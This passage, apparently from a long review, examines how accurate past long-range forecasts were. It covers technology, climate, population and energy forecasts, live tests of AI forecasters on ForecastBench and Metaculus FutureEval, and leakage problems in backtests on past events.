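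Very few of the exercises gave probabilities, so nobody can check the calibration of the rest. Muehlhauser also rarely found a simple forecast from the same period to compare them with. In one exercise from 1981, forecasters sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that wouldn't. They were right about 13 of them, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, but an informed person extending the trends of 1981 might have got more than 13 right.

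Muehlhauser's remaining reasons concern how people ran the exercises. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. The exercises were also not experiments, so a method that did better than another might simply have had easier questions. And past forecasters may have worked differently from those whose forecasts matter now. Many of Muehlhauser's colleagues, for example, had trained in giving well-calibrated probabilities.

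In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these forecasts. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists rate the forecasts, and they judged fewer than half to be good and timely. The panel gave high marks to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst failures.

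In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate and argues that Kahn and Wiener were greatly overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also published a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have given the items on the first list probabilities above 83%. If they had given each of those items 83%, their Brier score would have been 0.39, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every item. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the book is unclear about how far Kahn and Wiener meant to make predictions at all. The panel also disagreed widely about the vaguer items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

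### How the marking rule changes the result

Many technology forecasts name the year in which something will first happen, so the person marking them has to decide how close is close enough. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon. A 1990 forecast that a machine would first appear in 2000 counted as a success if the machine appeared between 1997 and 2003.

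*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38% to 39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed this test, but only 14% of the longer ones did. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that the long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses. That comparison depends on the definition of a random guess about a date, and Muehlhauser did not find theirs convincing.

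Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on expert opinion predicted the largest share of events that eventually happened, while those based on numerical trends were more accurate about timing. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology might therefore want a different forecaster from someone deciding when to build a factory.

Open Philanthropy then paid the same research group to repeat the exercise with forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects that also included population, energy and the economy. The resulting paper, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), drew on 16 documents, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990. The researchers found 761 forecasts in them that were clear enough to mark, and established what had happened for 435 (57%). They lacked the time or information to settle almost all of the rest.

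Under the same 30% rule, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for more than 20 years. Because the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and ten years on a 33-year one, these similar rates suggest that errors in timing grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. The rate for 11 to 20 years is more than twice what Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts with the same rule, which suggests that the choice of documents matters a great deal.

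The rule also produces some strange verdicts, which Muehlhauser describes in notes that Open Philanthropy published with the review. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast as a failure because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, which was just too early under the 30% rule. Another forecast, from 1975, correctly described the large antennas that would be tracking spacecraft in 1985, but it was counted as 13 years off because the antennas had been in place since 1972.

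Mullins reports success rates of 48% for forecasts based on numerical trends and 16% for those based on expert opinion. These figures can't show that one method is better, because each depends heavily on one document. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Half of the successful numerical forecasts come from a NASA report on space technology. Without that report, the success rate for numerical trends falls to 37%, close to the 35% for the whole collection.

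Kott and Perconti used a different rule and got a much more optimistic result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior scientists working for the US Army to mark them. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. A forecast counted as true if the technology was on sale, in use or fully tested anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had arrived, and the scientists could give partial credit. A 1996 forecast that cruise missiles would be stealthy could therefore earn full marks, although the US Air Force had such a missile, the AGM-129, by the early 1990s. The list also includes pairs of opposite forecasts, such as one that aircraft would carry powerful laser weapons by 2020 and one that they wouldn't.

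Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they counted predicted technologies that failed to appear but not important ones that nobody predicted. A forecaster can therefore do well on their measure despite missing the most important invention of the period.

Three studies that judged forecasts by different rules found that those about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that computing was already improving steadily in 1967 and continued to do so. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

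### Climate, sea level, population and energy

Unlike most human forecasters, numerical models have their assumptions written down, so people can find out afterwards why a projection was wrong. A climate model starts from an estimate of how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on economies and governments. It then calculates how strongly the climate will respond, which is a question of physics. A projection can be wrong because of an error in either the emissions estimate or the calculated response.

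Climate scientists separate the two using radiative forcing. It measures how much a change in greenhouse gases or other influences alters the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model from 1990 assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 watts over 30 years and projected 0.9 °C of warming, but forcing rose by 1 watt and the Earth warmed by 0.6 °C. The projection was 50% too high. However, the model and the real climate both warmed by 0.6 °C for each watt, so the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

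A second imaginary model also assumed 1.5 watts but projected 0.6 °C, exactly the warming that occurred, so its raw score is perfect. Yet its response was only 0.4 °C per watt, a third too weak, and it got the right answer because two errors cancelled out. The first model is the better choice for the next 30 years.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, comparing them with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and the number rose to 14 when the comparison allowed for errors in the assumed forcing. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published one of the projections that turned out too warm. They had assumed faster growth than occurred in methane and in chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases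 that governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol.

The earliest of these projections are the most impressive. In 1970 the world had not warmed for about three decades, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have predicted little or no warming. By 2000 the warming trend was clear, and extending it would have worked well without a climate model.

The corrected comparison shows whether the model's physics was sound, but someone planning a sea wall in 1988 needed an accurate temperature forecast, which also depended on getting emissions right. The correction is fair only if researchers apply it in the same way to every projection, including those that looked right, rather than using it to excuse failures.

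Sea level is a real case of errors that cancelled out. In *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked a projection from the mid-1990s by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its middle estimate was a rise of about 8 cm over 30 years, and satellites measured about 9 cm. But the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 cm, so its estimates for the other causes must have been too high overall. Because the ice sheets' share of the rise is growing, the same errors might not cancel out over the next 30 years.

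Population forecasts can also look more accurate than they are. A 1980 US government report forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, only 3% above the United Nations' current estimate of about 6.15 billion. But the forecast started from 1975, when the population was already 4.1 billion, and it overestimated the growth after that by about 10%. It was still more accurate than simply extending the trend, because continued growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.7 billion.

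In Mullins's collection, 41% of the forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 31% on energy, 30% on the environment and 18% on the economy. Only 4 of the 15 forecasts in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, succeeded. This low score is compatible with Hausfather and colleagues' good results, because the 15 forecasts covered more than temperature and a rule based on dates doesn't distinguish a wrong assumption about emissions from a wrong model.

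Energy use is harder to forecast than population because people change their behaviour when prices change, and better inputs can't correct a model that has no term for that response. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) mentions a 2002 review of long-range American energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980. The review found that forecasters had often underestimated surprises outside their models, such as the efficiency improvements that followed the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

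### Why a temperature is easier to forecast than a border

The Earth's average temperature combines measurements from thousands of places, so most local variations cancel out. Its trend also tends to persist, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the oceans warm slowly. Suppose the Earth warms by 0.02 °C a year, and each year differs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. A given year then has about a 76% chance of being warmer than the year five years earlier, and a more than 99.9% chance of being warmer than the year 30 years earlier. A longer horizon makes this forecast easier because the warming accumulates while the random variation stays the same size.

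The same warming barely helps with the question about the weather station at Abbeville, because the temperature on a single July day in one town varies by several degrees from year to year. A decade of warming raises the probability of a higher reading by only about three percentage points. Physics governs both temperatures, but the global annual average is far easier to predict than one reading.

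A border change is more like the weather on a single day. It may depend on one leader's decision or the result of one battle, and there aren't thousands of similar events to average over. A small error in a temperature forecast also has only a small effect on its score, whereas a country that almost breaks up counts as a complete "no". In 1995 Quebec's independence campaign lost a referendum by about one percentage point. If a few tens of thousands of voters had changed their minds, the forecasts that scored well would have scored badly.

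Some social outcomes have momentum too. Everyone who will be 40 in 2050 has already been born. A nuclear weapons programme usually takes years and leaves evidence, which may be why the specialists could identify the countries most likely to complete one. But a physical system can change abruptly, for example if part of an ice sheet collapses. So before trusting a forecast over decades, it helps to ask whether the outcome builds up slowly from many causes or depends on a few sudden events.

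### What carries over to AI systems

AI systems and human forecasters are predicting the same world, so the subjects that are harder for humans to forecast should mostly be harder for AI too. An AI system's 25-year forecasts of population or temperature should be better than its forecasts of secession. If it were equally confident in all three, that would be a reason for suspicion.

The individual accuracy scores don't tell us how accurate an AI system would be. The nuclear specialists' score of 0.034 reflects what 15 people knew in 1988 and 1997, so it can't show how well a language model would do on new questions about proliferation. Giving a current model the old questions wouldn't be a fair test either, because its training data will usually include the answers. Even among people, a good record on one subject was a poor guide to accuracy on another. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear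 weapons, but the border specialists did no better than anyone else.

Separating inputs from models could be very useful for AI systems, provided that someone asks for the inputs at the start. Tetlock and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. The first thought there was a 20% chance that the regime would survive, and a 90% chance that it would build a bomb if it did. The second reversed the two numbers. The regime survived and built a bomb, so the first forecaster was wrong about its survival and right about its intentions. An AI system can easily record such intermediate probabilities for thousands of questions.

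A language model would be harder to examine than a climate model. Researchers can rerun an old climate model with the emissions that actually occurred and see what it projects. To do the same with a language model in 2050, they would need the original model, its instructions and every document it had read, and the company may have retired the model by then. Scientists can also test a climate model's equations separately, for instance by measuring how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. A language model's forecast of a war has no comparable equations behind it, so researchers have to rely more on the model's past record.

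AI systems can at least solve the problem of having too few forecasters. Tetlock had answers from at most 47 people, while a laboratory could collect forecasts from thousands of differently designed systems in a day. But if only three countries acquire nuclear weapons in the next 25 years, there will be only three such events to test all those systems on.

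## Live tests of AI forecasters on open questions

In a live test, people and AI systems forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This rules out leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system, but the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. In two live tests that began in 2024, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, AI systems have gone from well behind expert human forecasters to roughly level with them. But most of the questions used for this comparison were settled within months, and ForecastBench's first ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034.

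### How a ForecastBench round works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench with little manual work. Every night a program collects possible questions from nine sources. Four are platforms where people bet or submit probabilities: Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Questions from these platforms, which the Institute calls "market questions", cover whatever interests the platforms' users, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

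The other five sources publish regularly updated data, including counts of protests and riots, economic statistics and share prices. The program turns these data into "dataset questions" by filling in templates. One such question, from September 2025, was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous year.

Every two weeks, the program draws a set of questions from this bank. The original sets had 1,000 questions, half of them combinations of two events, but *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes a smaller set of 250 market and 250 dataset questions. The program draws the questions ten days before the deadline, which leaves time to survey human forecasters when the Institute wants a comparison. AI developers can download the questions only on the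 last day and have 24 hours to submit answers.

Each question comes with a recent value. For a dataset question, this is the latest figure in the series, such as the 17.95 °C reading for Abbeville. For a market question, it is the platform's current price or crowd forecast, which the Institute withholds from some models.

After the deadline, a program checks for new outcomes every night and updates a public leaderboard. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the overall score. Developers gain little by skipping hard questions, because the program enters 50% for each missing forecast and excludes any system that answers fewer than 95% of the questions.

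### The long horizons

Karger and colleagues designed the benchmark so that models would answer each dataset question for eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. With the combination questions, this came to about 11,250 forecasts per model in each round, including 1,250 for ten years ahead.

The one-year forecasts from ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, came due in July 2025. The three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and the five-year forecasts in 2029, so as of December 2026 the benchmark has no outcomes for dataset forecasts with horizons longer than a year.

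The Institute still seems to collect the long forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's files, Dominus (2026) says that dataset questions took up to eight forecasts each in August 2026. When the Institute announced plans to update these questions in autumn 2026, it didn't mention the forecast horizons.

Much less is known about how accuracy changes with the horizon. In their first results, Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days into one score. In later announcements, the Institute compared market questions with dataset questions rather than short horizons with long ones. The Institute publishes the forecasts and outcomes, so anyone could calculate the scores for each horizon up to a year.

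New systems' scores cover even shorter periods. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. It can appear on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, with a score based only on 7-day forecasts.

### Provisional marks from the crowd

A market question about 2030 may stay open for years. The original design provisionally scored forecasts on such questions by the squared difference between the system's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. Once the question settled, the true outcome replaced the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that the provisional score gives a good early estimate of accuracy because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the settlement date nears.

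The method ranks forecasters correctly if the crowd's probability is the true chance of the event, because the provisional mark then differs from the expected Brier score by the same amount for every forecaster.

If the crowd is wrong, however, a system can get a better provisional mark by repeating the crowd's error. Suppose the crowd gives an event in 2040 a 5% chance, but the true chance is 20%. A system that correctly says 20% receives a provisional mark of 0.0225, while one that copies the crowd receives a perfect 0. Their expected final scores are 0.16 and 0.18, so the accurate system should eventually score better over many such questions. But the copier could have the better marks for years first, and a developer who used provisional marks to choose between the two would pick the copier.

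The main leaderboard may no longer use these marks. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 of their 90 market questions that had settled by August 2026. Leaving out open questions avoids rewarding forecasters for agreeing with the crowd, but it brings back the bias towards events that happen early.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

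The superforecasters answered only questions from July 2024, while a system released in 2026 answers only current ones. If the newer questions are easier, the new system will look better than it is. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced a correction for this. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and subtracts that from the forecaster's score. If the market scores 0.10 on a set of questions and a forecaster scores 0.08, the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.02. A forecaster who beat the market by 0.02 on easier questions would get the same adjusted score.

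Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of the systems that answered them. It treats each score as the sum of two numbers, one for the forecaster's skill and one for the question's difficulty. It can then compare two forecasters that answered different questions through a third that answered both sets.

Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old model scores 0.14. On the 2026 questions, the old model scores 0.20 and a new one scores 0.15. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.04 and the new model beats it by 0.05, so the new model ranks 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters.

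This works only if the old model is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. Models tend to get worse at current questions as their training data age. If ageing accounted for 0.02 of the old model's error in 2026, the new model's real advantage over it would be 0.03, and the superforecasters would be 0.01 ahead of the new model. To limit this, the Institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its knowledge cutoff is more than a year old.

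Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected in April 2026 that the comparison was extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness. Having superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions again could resolve it.

### How the gap closed

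In the first ForecastBench comparison, 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions, with an average of eight people answering each. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096. The median forecasts from a survey of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI system, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

By October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. This linear trend can't continue for long, since it would reach a perfect score in about 2032.

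The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, writes its own research questions, searches the web and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The Institute also tested whether the data were compatible with the systems and the superforecasters being equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

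None of these p-values is small enough to show a difference between the forecasters, but they don't show that the forecasters are equally good. Dominus gives 95% intervals for the market scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters, each extending about 0.017 either side of the score. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for their difference extends about 0.024 either side of the estimate. Superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 overall in 2025, which is less than that margin, so a 0.020 lead on market questions could easily go undetected.

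The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit AI systems matching superforecasters better than they fit AI systems beating them, because many of the intervals overlap substantially. It also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the superforecasters' 2024 answers get older. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026 but apparently hadn't published results by early December.

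Some changes in leaderboard scores have nothing to do with forecasting. The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, on which higher scores are better. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The Institute adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions before converting an adjusted score to the index, and Dominus found that this average had risen by more than a third.

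The index can also reward false certainty, because on a single question it depends only on the absolute error. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, first described the index as strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader pointed out the flaw. The ranking was unaffected, because the index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

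### FutureEval

Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments in which developers enter AI forecasting systems, or bots. It also pays a group of expert forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions, usually about 100. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions that settled between January and May.

For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. It then calculates the average difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores and multiplies it by 100. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score about −15 on that question. The table combines figures from Metaculus with those in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

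| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The bots' decline in early 2025 may be partly due to a change in the questions. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. The 2025 tournaments added numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tend to have a larger lead.

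Individual results in summer 2026 were less favourable to AI. Four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots lowered the bot team's score, to −12.1 against the Pros when all 274 bots were included.

These bots are usually more elaborate than an ordinary chatbot. Metaculus separately tests standard models with one simple prompt and a news search. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that these standard models could outperform the Pros by mid-2027, but the best specialised bots were already performing roughly as well as the Pros by spring 2026.

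AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, with others in second and fifth place. Winning one contest with hundreds of entrants takes some luck, but three AI systems finishing in the top five is harder to explain by luck.

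### How much comes from copying the crowd

On market questions, systems in ForecastBench's main tournament can see the platform's recent price or crowd forecast. GPT-4.5, the best model on these questions in October 2025, did little more than repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and that 26 of the 122 were identical to them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complained that the Institute's July 2026 announcement didn't address this problem.

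Dominus calculated that a system that submitted the supplied price for every market question in August 2026 would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 on those questions. The Institute's standard models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

Of 527 forecasters with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

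Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately, which gives p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Institute had drawn attention to it for being at the top of much the same leaderboard. Its p-value therefore probably overstates the certainty of the result.

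Cassi's system scored about 76.6, which copying market prices alone can't explain, because even the newer prices available on the deadline day would have scored only 72.3. But the system does use prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that when its forecast differs greatly from the market's, a language model reviews the difference and can change the forecast. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

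Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system explained one forecast by writing that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In September 2025, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast was slightly below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but certainty improves the Brier score on one decision by only about 0.006 over a 92% forecast, so it would take many such decisions to show better judgement.

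Using a good market price is sensible when one exists, but few active markets cover events in 2050, and long-range crowd forecasts are mostly untested. An AI system that depends on prices for its accuracy may therefore do much worse on long-range questions. The standard models' score of 51.5 suggests this could happen, although those models had no web search or other tools.

### Whether the questions and the human baseline were fair

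Good Judgment also argues that many market questions are too simple, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A table of figures could settle either one, as with dataset questions, whereas the company's clients ask about new political situations with little data. The Institute maintains that market questions often require judgement about unusual events.

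Dominus's figures partly support Good Judgment's objection. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considered them nearly certain. But the FutureEval results weaken the objection, because the best bots did about as well as the Pros on questions that Metaculus's staff write and select to cover important world events and largely avoid entertainment. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every competition "by a large margin", but this was no longer true of that year's tournaments.

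The company also complains that superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which, about halfway through, participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts. This was more collaboration than Good Judgment suggests, but less than a team would have following a question for months.

The comparison may also have been unfair to AI. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement pointed out that it compared one model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a single member's forecast. This matters less for the leading systems in 2026, which also combine several forecasts.

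Even if AI systems now match superforecasters on these questions, the tests provide little evidence about how accurate their forecasts are over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes AI as equal to or better than the best human forecasters on traditional questions but lists long-term forecasting as an open problem.

### The tested system retires before the outcome

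The first ten-year forecasts come due in 2034. They will show how accurate models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were, but developers were already replacing these models with better ones by 2025. Models also get worse at current questions as they age, so Metaculus ranks a model only on forecasts from its first year of use. On ForecastBench, a model's ten-year results arrive nine years after that first year ends.

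Long-range human forecasts have this problem to a lesser degree. A specialist who made forecasts in 1997 could still be working in 2022, with more experience but many of the same habits. An AI company can change how a model reasons, the data it is trained on and the confidence of its forecasts within a few months. In one run, for example, Cassi's system used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 with an outside search service, and the company has since changed how it gathers and organises information.

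The 2034 scores will still be useful. If a 2024 model forecasts a subject well, that subject is at least partly predictable ten years ahead. If it forecasts a subject badly, the subject may be unpredictable, or the model may have had a fault that later models don't share. Even a good score won't guarantee that a newer model is accurate, since changes in training could make it overconfident about distant events.

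### What an archive could preserve

The forecasts are the easiest part to keep. The Institute publishes each set of ForecastBench forecasts one day after submission. If other people keep copies, a developer can't later change or hide a forecast, and anyone with a copy can calculate a score in 2034 if the questions and data sources also survive.

To find out why a forecast was wrong, researchers would also need the system's prompts, its code and the web pages it read. They could then see whether it had missed an important fact or drawn a bad conclusion from the right ones. ForecastBench doesn't require entrants to publish their code or prompts, so Dominus could measure how closely forecasts matched market prices but couldn't tell whether the systems had copied them.

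Researchers could rerun a model in 2034 with corrected inputs, as they do with old climate models, if they still had its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs it. They would have to block the model's access to newer information. The companies behind the leading models usually keep the weights private, so those companies would have to preserve the weights or entrust them to someone else.

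A new model would not have a ten-year record, but it could answer old questions that are still open. A model released in 2030 could forecast the 2034 temperature at Abbeville four years ahead. If it did better than a 2024 model had on the same question, that might be because it was a better forecaster or because it had six more years of information. Running the 2024 model again in 2030 with the same new information would help separate the two explanations, but only if someone had kept its weights.

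## Tests on past events with present-day models

A backtest avoids the long wait of a live test by having a model forecast past events as if from an earlier date. If researchers could confine a model to what people knew in 2016, they could score thousands of its ten-year forecasts in an afternoon. But present-day models were trained on text about the years since then, and nobody has found a dependable way to make them forecast without using that knowledge. To be sure a model hasn't already learned the outcomes, a backtest has to use events from after its training data ends, which for the leading models usually means the last few months.

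### How a backtest works

The researcher starts with a question whose outcome is known, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. The researcher then chooses an as-of date, say 1 January 2023, and asks the model to forecast as if that were today's date. The model receives the question, an instruction to use nothing newer and, usually, a search tool that should return only pages published by then. It answers with a probability, which the researcher can score immediately because there was no ceasefire.

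A test on past events takes minutes, and a system released next year can answer the same questions as one released today. But the score measures forecasting only if no information about the outcomes leaks in through the model's training, the search tool or the choice of questions.

### Memory and uncertain cutoffs

A language model learns from text collected up to its knowledge cutoff. If an event happened before then, the training text may report the outcome, and the model can repeat it instead of forecasting it. This can happen even if the question itself wasn't in the training text. For example, an article about a new president's first week in office is enough to answer a question about who won the election.

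The usual precaution is to ask only about events after a model's training cutoff, but stated cutoff dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish them to warn users about out-of-date answers, not to guarantee that a model has no newer information. The date may cover only the main body of training text, and later training on users' preferences can add more recent information.

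The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it normally replied that it knew of no meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove its training data covered the meeting, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

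A model has no information about events after its release, unless the developer later adds news to its standing instructions. A cautious researcher can test only on events after the release date, or only on those at least a few months after the stated training cutoff. Either precaution shortens the period available for testing.

### Search results from the future

Many backtests rely on the date filter of an ordinary search engine. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 settled Metaculus questions. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model rate how much later information each page revealed. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the opening date,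 and for 41% it returned at least one page that gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database first published in 2017 included North Korean launches up to 2023. Others were old articles shown beside newer content, such as a 2016 article next to a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date on the page wouldn't have caught the later information. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

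El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read only the pages with the worst leaks. Leakage can therefore make a forecaster that is barely better than a coin toss look excellent. The difference isn't an estimate of how much leakage improves a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions with known leaks and removed the clean pages that would normally dilute them.

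About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the as-of date was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change. A ten-year backtest would need as-of dates well before 2021.

A page that hasn't changed can still leak information about later events through its position in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got articles about American politics, although the date had little connection with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. This happens because today's ranking programs are trained on data that reflects what later became important. A program that only matches words would avoid this, as would a ranking model trained before the as-of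 date, but both might find less useful evidence.

Databases can also contain information from after the forecast date. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer report the original figures. A model asked to forecast as an investor in 2000 might therefore receive figures that no investor had at the time.

### Questions that give away their answers

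Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" in 2025. A model with the information that this is a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer must be "no", even if its training data doesn't mention her death.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset concerned events that had settled early, so a model could answer them without forecasting. In another dataset, the share was at least 10%.

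These shares would be much higher in a long-range backtest. If questions written in 2020 ask whether something will happen by 2030, the only ones settled by 2026 are those where it has already happened, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whatever the answer. That rules out every ten-year question written less than ten years ago.

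Writing the questions afterwards causes other problems. Researchers often generate them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. In one such dataset, simple programs could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right from patterns in the questions. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests the answer. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

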